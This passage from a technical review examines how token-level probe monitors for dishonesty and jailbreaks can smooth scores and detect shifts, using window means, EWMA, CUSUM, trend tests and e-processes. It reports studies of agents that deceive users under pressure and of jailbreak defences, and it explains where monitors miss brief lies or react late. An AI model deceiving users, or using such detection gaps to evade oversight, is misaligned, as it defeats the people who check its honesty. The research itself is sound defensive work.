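| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

All but two of the deceptive runs involved falsification, so the test provides almost no evidence about concealment or equivocation. The false-alarm rates are also per turn, while the detection rates are per run. If errors were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of 16 turns, the benchmark's average length.

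A run's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so it ignores their order and can't distinguish a brief spike from a lasting rise. The hidden states come from GLM processing a finished transcript, so even the full series of scores would not show how Gemini's internal state changed.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied when the pressure arrived. They took 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an authority notice at the start. When they delayed the notice to turn 2, the agent deceived the user in only 12 of 23 judged runs. An early notice may have more influence on the agent's plan. But they chose these tasks because the agent had deceived the user in them, so rerunning them with no delay would probably also have produced some of the drop.

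### Changes in uncertainty on TruthfulQA

Other internal quantities also shift during generation. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness rather than honesty, using questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. At each token, the study calculated the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

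| Model | First fifth of the answer | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.865 | 0.477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.528 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.508 | 0.996 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.245 | 0.500 |

Uncertainty, measured by entropy, fell in two models and rose in the other two, even on the same questions. These figures are averages for each model and don't separate true answers from false ones, so they can't show whether rising entropy accompanies a turn towards falsehood.

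Adeseye and colleagues also report "representational drift", which they describe in one place as the change in hidden states between consecutive tokens and in another as the change between layers. Drift was largest in Gemma (1,601) and smallest in Llama (10), and they link high drift to high entropy. However, Gemma's hidden states are hundreds of times larger than Llama's. Dividing each model's drift by the average size of its hidden states gives 0.25 for Gemma and 0.74 for Llama, which reverses their order. The apparent link between drift and entropy may therefore only reflect differences in scale.

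### Late reversals and changes nobody has observed

A response could also head toward one outcome and change near the end. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studies this kind of change in correctness. It puts reasoning models under pressure for several rounds and finds the first round in which a correct answer becomes wrong. It then checks whether the reasoning in that round still reaches the right conclusion. If it does, the reversal happened between the reasoning and the answer. This could be dishonesty if the reasoning reflects what the model believes, but this test measures only correctness.

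Yuan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in deceptive recommendations. They cut off Gemma 3 27B's reasoning just before it revealed the decision and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome. The predictions were right for about 97% of the honest outcomes but only 53% of the deceptive ones, so nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that seemed to lead to honesty. In the tests with forced answers, however, the answer usually settled long before the reasoning ended. Some late reversals in the text may therefore come after the model's inclination has already changed.

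The evidence is strongest for sudden flips, because they appear in both forced answers and resampled endings. The only evidence for gradual build-up is a growing difference between groups of runs. A slow rise in dishonesty within a single response and a late reversal in honesty itself are still conjecture.

None of these experiments followed an honesty probe token by token while measuring honesty independently at the same points. We therefore don't know whether the probe's score would jump at a commitment or stay high throughout a deceptive segment. The existing measurements are also too coarse to detect brief changes. Merrill and Srivastava measured once per sentence, and their sentences average 9 to 15 words, so a change that reversed within a few tokens could fall between two measurements.

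## What do sliding windows and running averages do to the signal?

Without finer measurements, anyone building a monitor has to choose how long a high score must last before it counts. A simple approach is to compare the average of the last few scores with the alarm threshold. One high score among low ones, as in series A, has little effect on this average, but a lasting jump, as in series B, raises it within a few tokens.

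### Averages and maxima

The table lists six ways to combine the scores up to token t. N is the number of tokens in the window, and α is a number between 0 and 1.

| Statistic | Value at token t | Effect of old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Window mean | (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + s_(t−N+1)) / N | None after N tokens |
| Truncated mean | Window mean without the k highest and k lowest scores | None after N tokens |
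| EWMA | eₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·eₜ₋₁ | Shrinks by a factor of 1 − α per token |
| Running mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ) / t | Same weight as new scores |
| Cumulative maximum | mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, sₜ) | The highest score counts until the end |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest window mean so far | The highest window counts until the end |

With a window of four tokens, the window means of the three series are:

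| Token | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (spike) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| B (step) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | **0.625** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C (ramp) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | **0.55** | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

If the alarm requires a mean above 0.5, A never triggers it. A's mean peaks at 0.375 and stays there for four tokens because the spike remains in the window that long. B triggers the alarm at token 10, two tokens after the jump. C triggers it at token 7, one token after its score first passes 0.5.

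A truncated mean, which drops the highest and lowest of the four scores and averages the other two, removes the spike. A stays at 0.25 throughout, while B and C trigger the alarm at the same tokens as before. But this method would also remove the signal from a real lie one token long. In Zou and colleagues' gradebook example, the only false part of the answer was the grade, B+.

An EWMA gradually reduces the weight of older scores instead of dropping them at a sharp cut-off. A score from k tokens ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ, so with α = 0.2 the latest score has weight 0.2, the one before it has 0.16, and the latest ten account for about 90% of the total. Starting from 0.25, this average peaks at 0.35 for A and triggers the alarm at token 11 for B and token 8 for C. With α = 0.5 it reacts faster, but A's spike raises it to 0.52 and causes a false alarm. An EWMA also needs to store only one number,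 whereas a window mean needs the last N scores.

The running mean responds less to each new score as the text gets longer, since the newest score has a weight of only 1/t. At token 1,000, a single score can move the mean by at most 0.001. The running mean passes 0.5 at token 10 for C, compared with the token 15 calculated earlier for B.

The cumulative maximum has the opposite problem. It triggers the alarm for A at token 8 and then stays at 0.8, even though every later score is low. False alarms also become more likely as the text gets longer. If each honest token had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability of a false alarm would be about 10% after 100 tokens and 63% after 1,000.

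Training can make the maximum token score more reliable by discouraging isolated peaks. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a guard from Ant Group that scores each generated token for unsafe content, not dishonesty. Its training gives extra weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each response, so a spike in a safe response gets a larger correction. In three tests, the highest token score separated safe from unsafe responses with an average AUROC of 98.9%, versus 97.4% for the same architecture trained with equal weights.

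The maximum of rolling means reduces the effect of short spikes but keeps evidence from anywhere in the response. With four-token windows, its final values are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.85 for C, so unlike the plain maximum, it separates the spike from the step. A live alarm would go off no earlier or later with it than with the window mean, because both first pass the threshold at the same token. It is useful for giving a whole response a single score, but like the overall mean, it gives B and its reverse the same score.

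### How long should the window be?

Longer windows suppress spikes more strongly but delay the alarm. With the threshold still at 0.5, the series give:

| Window length | Peak mean for A | Alarm for B | Alarm for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.80 (false alarm) | Token 8 | Token 6 |
| 2 tokens | 0.50 | Token 9 | Token 6 |
| 4 tokens | 0.375 | Token 10 | Token 7 |
| 8 tokens | 0.31 | Token 12 | Token 9 |

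The two-token window avoids a false alarm only because A's mean equals the threshold without exceeding it. A slightly higher spike would cause a false alarm.

The delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose the score jumps from a usual level b to a higher level h, and the threshold c lies between them. After k high scores, the window mean is b + k(h − b)/N, so it exceeds c when

k > N(c − b)/(h − b)

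B jumps from an average of 0.25 to an average of 0.75, so the window's average exceeds a threshold of 0.5 only when high scores fill more than half the window. In a 16-token window that takes nine tokens, so a lie that raised the score for only eight would not trigger the alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would reduce the requirement to four tokens, but ordinary fluctuations would then cross it more often.

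Averaging reduces random fluctuations in the probe's scores. If the noise in successive scores is independent, a mean of N scores has a standard deviation √N times smaller, so averaging over four tokens halves the noise and averaging over 16 cuts it to a quarter. The reduction is smaller when the noise in neighbouring scores is positively correlated.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic study of defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), tested different window lengths. The system smooths the probe's raw values, before any sigmoid. Performance improved as the window grew from one token to around 16, then declined with more smoothing.

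Sixteen tokens is roughly one sentence, which seems a sensible starting point for honesty as well. The best length could differ, though, because a jailbroken response may stay harmful for paragraphs, while a lie may take up a few words between honest sentences.

### TrajGuard: several averages in one monitor

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a truncated mean, an EWMA and a persistence rule to defend against jailbreaks. Its scores measure harmfulness, not honesty. Liu and colleagues found that the hidden states of a jailbreak prompt often resemble those of a harmless prompt, but drift towards the region occupied by harmful requests during the reply.

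TrajGuard doesn't train a probe. Before deployment, Liu and colleagues collect hidden states from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. At each of eight layers, they fit a normal distribution to each group, which gives a benign region and a harmful one. They use the eight layers where jailbreaks lie closest to the edge of the harmful region. During generation, the system works as follows:

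1. At each layer, it averages the hidden states of the last three tokens and reduces the result to 64 dimensions.
2. It measures the distance from this point to the centre of each region and subtracts the harmful distance from the benign one. A positive result means that the point is closer to the harmful region. The distances are Mahalanobis distances, which take into account how widely each region spreads in each direction.
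3. It takes a truncated mean of these differences over the last eight tokens, then averages the eight layers to get one value, r̄ₜ.
4. It updates an EWMA, pₜ = 0.2·r̄ₜ + 0.8·pₜ₋₁, which starts at 0.
5. If pₜ reaches the threshold at three consecutive tokens, it pauses the response.
6. A language model, the judge, reads the request and the response so far and answers SAFE or UNSAFE. By default, the monitored model acts as its own judge.
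7. If the answer is UNSAFE, the response ends. If it is SAFE, the system sets pₜ back to 0, clears the count of consecutive tokens and lets the response continue.

The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the scores on benign validation data.

This smoothing delays the score. If we treat the truncated mean as an ordinary mean, the information in pₜ is on average 8.5 tokens old: one token from the three-token average, 3.5 from the eight-token window and four from the EWMA. The persistence rule adds two more tokens of delay.

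An EWMA falls slowly after a peak, so without the reset in the last step, the same few tokens could trigger repeated calls to the judge. If r̄ₜ stayed at twice the threshold after a reset, the EWMA would take four tokens to pass the threshold again, and the next call would come at the sixth token.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on four chat models, using 100 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. GPT-4o decided whether each attack had succeeded. The average success rates were:

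| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

The paper's headline defence rate of 95% appears to be 100% minus the average success rate of attacks against TrajGuard, so it includes attacks that would have failed anyway. TrajGuard reduced successful attacks by about 92% compared with the undefended models. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, did almost as well on average and slightly better on Mistral, even though it read only the prompt in this test. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the protection comes from smoothing hidden states over time.

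For most kinds of attack, TrajGuard stopped the response after an average of about 18 to 33 tokens. It stopped DeepInception attacks, which hide the request in an elaborate role play, after about 86 tokens, two thirds of the 128-token limit for the tests.

### How much of this does the smoothing do?

In an ablation (a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes), Liu and colleagues ran the monitor without the judge and the judge without the monitor. Without the monitor, the judge read the response every 40 tokens. The results for Vicuna on harmless requests were:

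| Configuration | Increase in false positives | Added time per response |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor without judge | 18.4 points | 0.8 ms |
| Judge every 40 tokens, without monitor | 1.0 point | 750.2 ms |
| Both | 1.0 point | 189.9 ms |

The judge therefore accounts for almost all of the low false-positive rate. The monitor mainly makes the system faster by calling the judge less often. It called the judge 0.06 times per request on general instructions and 0.47 times per request on harmless questions that touch on sensitive topics. The ablation doesn't include attack success rates, so it doesn't show how well the monitor alone would catch jailbreaks.

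According to the paper's text, false positives rise "to" 18.4%, but the table lists 18.4% as the increase. This matters because undefended Vicuna already had a false-positive rate of 37.0% on the sensitive questions, presumably because it refused many of them itself. In another table, the full system adds 1.5 points to the false-positive rate on the sensitive questions and none on the general instructions.

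The increase of 18.4 points is much larger than the 0.5% of benign scores that exceeded the threshold during calibration. One likely reason is that the percentile applies to individual scores, while false positives are counted per response, and each response contains many scores that could exceed the threshold. Requiring three consecutive high scores helps less than it would if the scores were independent, because the EWMA makes neighbouring scores similar. The sensitive questions may also produce higher scores than the benign data used for calibration.

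A judge couldn't reliably remove an honesty monitor's false alarms in the same way. A judge can recognise harmful instructions by reading them, but a lie can read exactly like an honest answer, so a judge that sees only the conversation may have no way to tell whether the alarm was correct.

Liu and colleagues also varied the window length and the number of consecutive high scores required on Vicuna, with the judge in place:

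| Setting | Attack success | Increase in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 4 tokens | 7% | 2.4 points |
| Window of 8 tokens (default) | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Window of 12 tokens | 3% | 1.3 points |
| 1 high score | 2% | 8.9 points |
| 3 consecutive high scores (default) | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 5 consecutive high scores | 10% | 0.8 points |

The paper labels the attack rates here as 0.07%, 0.05% and so on, but they are almost certainly fractions, because the default value matches the fraction 0.05 in the paper's main results.

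The 12-token window improved both measures, but Liu and colleagues kept the eight-token window to limit the delay. Jailbroken replies probably stay harmful long enough to fill 12 tokens, so the extra smoothing has little downside for them, but a brief lie might end sooner.

The number of consecutive high scores required affected false positives more than the window length did. When the judge is used, TrajGuard adds a false positive only if the judge mistakenly returns UNSAFE, so the extra errors when one high score is enough probably occur because TrajGuard calls the judge more often.

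### Rolling windows in long conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues introduced the maximum of rolling means as a way for probes to score a whole text. Their probes detect conversations in which a model's output, such as medical or financial advice, could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on hidden states from Llama-3.3-70B, using artificial examples, and tested them on several other datasets.

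Taking the maximum of rolling means, with a 40-token window, did worse than averaging over the whole text. The best results came from the plain mean and two weighted averages, one that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens and one that learns its weights. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on context from the whole conversation, whereas in the medical dialogues a few specific words may be enough to indicate them.

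Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found rolling windows far more useful in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts contained whole code repositories. The harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before, after or among the repositories.

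Their main rolling probe computes averages with learned weights within each ten-token window, then takes the highest result across all windows. The table compares it with other probes on the long prompts. The last column is a weighted error over all tests, long and short, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False positives on long prompts | Weighted error |
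|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest EWMA (α = 0.5) | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Learned weights, highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Highest individual tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Learned weights over all tokens, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

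The plain mean fails because the rest of the prompt dilutes the attack's score. If a harmful request took up 10,000 of 900,000 tokens and scored 1 while everything else scored 0.1, the mean would be only 0.11. A probe with learned weights could in principle pick out the request, but one trained only on short prompts mostly failed to.

The EWMA probe smoothed too little for such a long text. Kramár and colleagues trained it as an ordinary mean probe and computed the maximum of the EWMA only when they applied it. With α = 0.5, half of each reading comes from a single token, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has many chances to produce an isolated high value. They also chose the alarm thresholds on short prompts, which have far fewer chances. The probe caught nearly all the attacks, but its false alarms made its weighted error worse than the mean probe's.

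The ten-token window largely avoids both problems. The fairest comparison is with the other probe that uses learned weights and short training prompts. Missed attacks fell from 87.88% with that probe to 3.03% with the ten-token window, while false positives rose from zero to 1.23%. False positives also rose in harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, from 3.28% to 11.48%. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data. When they resampled these training runs, the ten-token rolling probe had the lower weighted error in more than 99.6% of comparisons.

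Training on long prompts solved the problem without a window but took 22 times the resources, so the rolling probe's main advantage is generalizing from short examples. Kramár and colleagues found that learned weights over the whole text worked well when the training and test data were similar.

The two studies' results support different conclusions, probably because the studies had different detection targets. A conversation's stakes may depend on the whole conversation, while a request for an attack can appear in one small part. The studies also used different window lengths and very different amounts of text, so the targets may not explain the whole difference in results.

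A model could play a deceptive role throughout a response, which an overall mean might detect best, or slip a single false claim into an honest report, which would suit a rolling window better. An overall mean like the one in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* could miss a short lie after long reasoning. If 980 tokens scored 0.2 and the 20 tokens of a lie scored 0.9, the overall mean would be 0.214, while the highest ten-token mean would be 0.9. But an honest response of the same length contains 991 ten-token windows, and any one of them could cause a false alarm.

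## How can a monitor tell a trend or a lasting shift from noise?

A window mean measures how high the recent scores are, but not whether they are still rising or how often noise alone would produce a rise that large. Statisticians have two families of test for this. A trend test checks whether later scores tend to be higher than earlier ones, and a change-point test looks for a moment when the scores shifted to a new level and stayed there.

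### Slopes and the Mann-Kendall test

The simplest trend test fits a straight line through the last n scores and checks whether its slope differs from zero. The least-squares slope is

slope = Σ (t − t̄)(sₜ − s̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t̄ and s̄ are the average position and the average score in the window. The slope is easy to interpret because it gives the average change per token. But one extreme score can tilt the whole line. With an eight-token window, series A has a slope of 0.046 at token 8, almost half that of the steady ramp in C, and all of it comes from the spike.

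The Mann-Kendall test is less sensitive to extreme scores because it uses only their order. It compares every pair of scores in the window and computes

S = number of rising pairs − number of falling pairs

Tied pairs count as zero. (Pineau and Razakarivony (2022), in *Universal hidden monotonic trend estimation with contrastive learning*, subtract the other way round, so a rising series gets a negative S in their formula.) Eight scores form 28 pairs, so S lies between −28 and 28. If the n scores are independent and have no trend, S averages zero and has variance

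Var(S) = n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 18

which is 65.3 for eight scores. Each group of m equal scores lowers the variance by m(m − 1)(2m + 5)/18. Dividing by the standard deviation puts S on a common scale:

Z = (S − 1) / √Var(S) for positive S, and (S + 1) / √Var(S) for negative S

Without a trend, Z exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time, so a monitor that looks only for rises could use that value as its threshold. On eight-token windows, and assuming that B goes on alternating between 0.7 and 0.8 after token 12, the three series give:

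| Series | Token | Slope per token | S | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (spike) | 8 | 0.046 | 7 | 0.82 |
| A (spike) | 12 | −0.001 | 3 | 0.27 |
| B (step) | 12 | 0.094 | 15 | 1.81 |
| B (step) | 15 | −0.005 | −4 | −0.43 |
| C (ramp) | 8 | 0.100 | 28 | 3.34 |
| C (ramp) | 12 | 0.052 | 28 | 3.34 |

The test doesn't detect the spike but strongly detects the ramp. It also detects the step, because the score rises in most pairs that have one score before the jump and one after it. A high Z therefore doesn't show that the score rose gradually. The slope doesn't distinguish a gradual rise from a step either, since B at token 12 has nearly the same slope as C at token 8.

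B shows a more serious problem for a live monitor. Its Z exceeds 1.64 only at tokens 10 and 12. By token 15 the window contains only high scores, and the test detects no trend. A trend test stops signaling once scores level off, even if they stay high, so a monitor that relied on it alone would have to keep a record of the earlier alarm.

C's two rows show that S doesn't depend on the size of a rise. C rises by 0.1 per token at first and later by only 0.02, but S is 28 in both rows. A series that rose from 0.100 to 0.107 in steps of 0.001 would also score 28, so a monitor needs a separate check that the rise is large enough to matter.

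In return, a trend test gives early warning of a ramp. If the test used all the scores so far instead of waiting for eight, C would give S = 6 and Z = 1.70 at token 4, when the score is only 0.4. The normal approximation is rough for so few scores, but four independent scores have only a 1 in 24 chance (4.2%) of appearing in rising order.

Trends in text can also depend on how they are measured. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) applied the Mann-Kendall trend test to the entropy of each word across a document. Entropy generally fell when computed with a neural model and rose when computed with n-gram models, which predict each word from only the last few. The paper leaves these results out of its main text because they depended heavily on where the series was cut off. A trend in a probe's score could be just as sensitive to the choice of probe and the length of the response.

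### CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, detects lasting shifts. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. It adds up how far each score lies above a reference level and returns to zero whenever the sum would become negative. With a reference level of 0.5,

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 0.5), starting from W₀ = 0

and the monitor raises an alarm when Wₜ exceeds a threshold, here 0.7.

| Token | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
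|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (spike) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (step) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| C (ramp) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.92** | 1.26 | 1.62 | 2.0 |

A never triggers the alarm, because the low score after the spike offsets the spike. B triggers the alarm at token 10 and C at token 9. The sum keeps growing while the score stays high, so the CUSUM alarm stays on, whereas the trend test stops signaling.

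The four-token window mean from the previous section also detected B at token 10, and it detected C two tokens earlier than CUSUM did. CUSUM's advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a window length, since its detection time depends on the size of the shift. Two tokens of 0.9 after a run of low scores add 0.8 and trigger the alarm, while a score that settles at 0.6 takes eight tokens to do so. A single token can add at most 0.5, so an isolated spike can't trigger the alarm.

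CUSUM also estimates when the change began. The estimate is the first token after the running sum was last zero. For B this is token 8, which is correct. For C it is token 6, although the ramp began at token 1, because the sum stays at zero until the score passes the reference level.

A common choice for the reference level is the midpoint between the usual average and the average expected after a change. For B, which moves from 0.25 to 0.75, the midpoint is 0.5. If the level is too low, ordinary scores accumulate. With a reference level of 0.2, a harmless series that alternated between 0.2 and 0.3 would add 0.1 at every second token and trigger the alarm at token 16.

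Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. The mean time between false alarms is the average number of honest tokens a monitor processes before it raises an alarm by mistake. Detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of a change and the alarm, which is two for B. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially, because a longer run of high scores has to occur by chance. Doubling a high threshold would roughly double the delay and lengthen the time between false alarms from, say, 100 tokens to 10,000.

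Requiring a run of consecutive high scores before raising an alarm is a cruder way to ignore spikes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested runs of 1, 16 and 64 tokens in probes for language model failures in general. Longer runs suppress isolated false alarms, so the threshold can be lower at the same false-alarm rate. With the lower threshold, the probes flagged more tokens before a failure, but the first alarm came no earlier because the run still had to finish. CUSUM has no fixed waiting period, so very high scores can trigger it sooner.

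### CUSUM on the entropy of a prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, applied CUSUM to prompts, rather than generated text, to detect adversarial suffixes. These are strings that an automated search adds to harmful requests to jailbreak a model. Some read fluently, so detectors that look for improbable text miss them.

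Alshaalan and Rodrigues measure the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each token of the user's message. Their baseline is the system prompt, which is fixed in a given deployment. They subtract the median system-prompt entropy from each value, divide by an outlier-resistant measure of the spread in system-prompt entropy, and add up the results with CUSUM.

They tested CUSUM on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that the text's overall improbability couldn't separate the two groups. On LLaMA-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.88. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.82. The best detector based on windows of improbable text reached 0.74. CUSUM also located the attacks better, with 79.6% of its alarms falling inside the suffix, compared with 17 to 46% for the window methods.

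The main experiments set the reference level at the baseline, with no margin. Ordinary fluctuations then average zero rather than pulling the sum down, so the sum tends to reach higher values in longer prompts. Lowering the reference level to half a unit below the baseline improved F1 on all six models tested. But with that setting, even baseline text pushes the sum steadily upwards, so part of the improvement could come from prompt length instead of a detected change.

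An honesty monitor could use a baseline from the same conversation. But a system prompt may be a poor source for that baseline, because a probe may score instructions differently from the model's own words.

### Steps and ramps in finished responses

Which kind of test is more useful depends on whether real scores change abruptly or gradually. Researchers can study this in finished responses, where they can also see the tokens after a change.

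Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested for changes in GPT-3.5's likely final answer as it responded to test questions. At each token of a response, they took the likely alternative tokens, let the model finish from each one many times, and recorded the final answers. This gave a probability for every answer at every token. A Bayesian change-point model then divided the series into segments, each with its own level and slope. The researchers accepted a change if the data favoured at least one change point over none by a factor of more than nine.

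Many responses contained abrupt changes. In one, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, when the probability moved to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. This is a change in what the model will answer and is not evidence about its honesty.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tests more directly whether changes come as sudden steps or gradual ramps. It tracks the value of a model's reasoning for reaching the answer at each reasoning step, and fits a series of constant levels with jumps between them. If the levels were constant, a trend test inside each segment would find a trend in 5% of segments. It found one in 10.6 to 15.2%, depending on the setup. Constant levels with jumps are therefore a reasonable approximation, but some of the changes are gradual. Merrill and Srivastava found a similar pattern for deception, where the results from resampled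 endings stayed flat and then jumped. Both results favour CUSUM over a trend test, though neither study used a probe's scores.

### Why autocorrelation makes p-values too small

The variance formula for S assumes the scores are independent. Neighbouring probe scores probably aren't, because each hidden state draws on the same earlier text. If each score partly repeats the one before, a chance rise lasts for several tokens and produces many rising pairs. S then ends up further from zero than the formula predicts, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme when there is no trend, comes out too small.

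Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, describe a correction by Hamed and Rao, the modified Mann-Kendall test. It keeps S and multiplies its variance by

1 + 2 / (n(n − 1)(n − 2)) · Σ (n − i)(n − i − 1)(n − i − 2) · ρ(i)

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n − 1, and ρ(i) is the correlation between the ranks of scores i tokens apart. Suppose this correlation is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for scores two apart, and so on. For eight scores, the variance grows by a factor of 1.86. B's Z falls from 1.81 to 1.33, which is below the threshold, and C's falls from 3.34 to 2.45. A monitor that used the uncorrected test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would really have a rate of about 11%.

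Smoothing the scores first makes the problem worse. Two successive four-token means share three of their four scores, so their correlation is 0.75 even when the original scores are independent. Applying the uncorrected test to eight such means would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulated population model by testing for a trend in a statistic computed over moving windows. A result at the 90th percentile with windows of 5% of the series' length fell to the 60th percentile with windows of 50%. A trend test on an honesty probe should therefore use the raw scores.

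The correction requires an estimate of ρ(i), and eight tokens are far too few for that. A real trend also looks like autocorrelation. For example, the ranks of C's first eight scores have a correlation of 0.63 between neighbours simply because the scores rise. It would be safer to estimate ρ(i) from many honest responses in advance. Autocorrelation can also mislead CUSUM, because a run of correlated, moderately high scores can push the sum over a threshold chosen for independent scores.

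### Testing again at every token

Even a correct p-value applies to only one test, but a live monitor tests again at every token. A 100-token response contains 12 non-overlapping eight-token windows. If the scores were independent and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm across these windows would be 46%. Testing the overlapping windows as well would raise it further.

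Tests based on an e-process stay valid however often someone checks the result. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses them to find hidden watermarks in generated text. An e-process is like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at every token that something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected capital is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, even if the text never ends.

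Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, give a simple version. At each token, the monitor multiplies its capital by

1 + λ(sₜ − μ₀)

where μ₀ is the reference level and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The guarantee holds if the expected score of a healthy response, given everything before it, never exceeds μ₀.

The drawback is a long delay. With μ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.99, the seven low scores at the start of series B shrink the capital to 0.13, and it doesn't reach 20 until token 30. CUSUM avoids these early losses by resetting. If the capital were reset to 1 whenever it fell below 1, B would trigger the alarm at token 21. But each reset creates another opportunity for the capital to reach 20 by chance, so the 5% guarantee would no longer cover the whole response.

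Ettifouri and colleagues use the version with resets to detect failing mathematical reasoning in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their score combines repetition in the text with sudden rises in entropy. In a first run with a reference level of 0.15, the alarm went off on 93 to 95% of generations. They then raised the level to 0.41, the 90th percentile of token scores in healthy responses. After this change, about 60% of the alarms were for responses that failed, compared with a base failure rate of 38%. The false-alarm rate still exceeded the nominal 5%, and the pilot covered only 100 problems.

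Autocorrelation is part of the reason. The guarantee requires that the expected next score, given the preceding text, never exceed 0.41. A healthy response can average below 0.41 and still have stretches where the expected next score is above it.

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives up the guarantee and sets the threshold by experiment. It scores overlapping 64-token windows and compares each score only with those of reference windows at a similar position, because scores can drift as a response gets longer even when the response is healthy. On one set of mathematics problems, a threshold of 11.4 triggered alarms on 3 of 62 healthy responses. A harder set needed a threshold of 47.7 to get about the same rate, 14 of 299. A CUSUM threshold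 chosen on one kind of text may therefore be useless on another.

After an alarm, the system deletes part of the response and generates it again. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4% on the first set and didn't improve on the second. In an exploratory run on the first set, removing the reset left accuracy unchanged, so this experiment provides no evidence that the reset helps.

A monitor can restart its test and still guarantee a limit on its total error rate. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) tests whether a model has generated enough to support its answer, and restarts the test when the entropy starts to drift. It divides the total error rate δ among the segments between restarts, giving the j-th segment 6δ/(π²j²). These shares never add up to more than δ, however many restarts there are, but each restart makes the next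 alarm harder to trigger. For δ = 5%, the first three segments get 3.0%, 0.8% and 0.3%, so the capital has to reach 33, then 132, then 296.

Another approach models the dependence between scores directly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method that divides the probability of the whole score sequence so far under failing responses by its probability under successful ones. Correlated scores don't invalidate the test because it uses the whole sequence. However, the method requires estimating these probabilities from examples, which would take a lot of data for a long probe trajectory.

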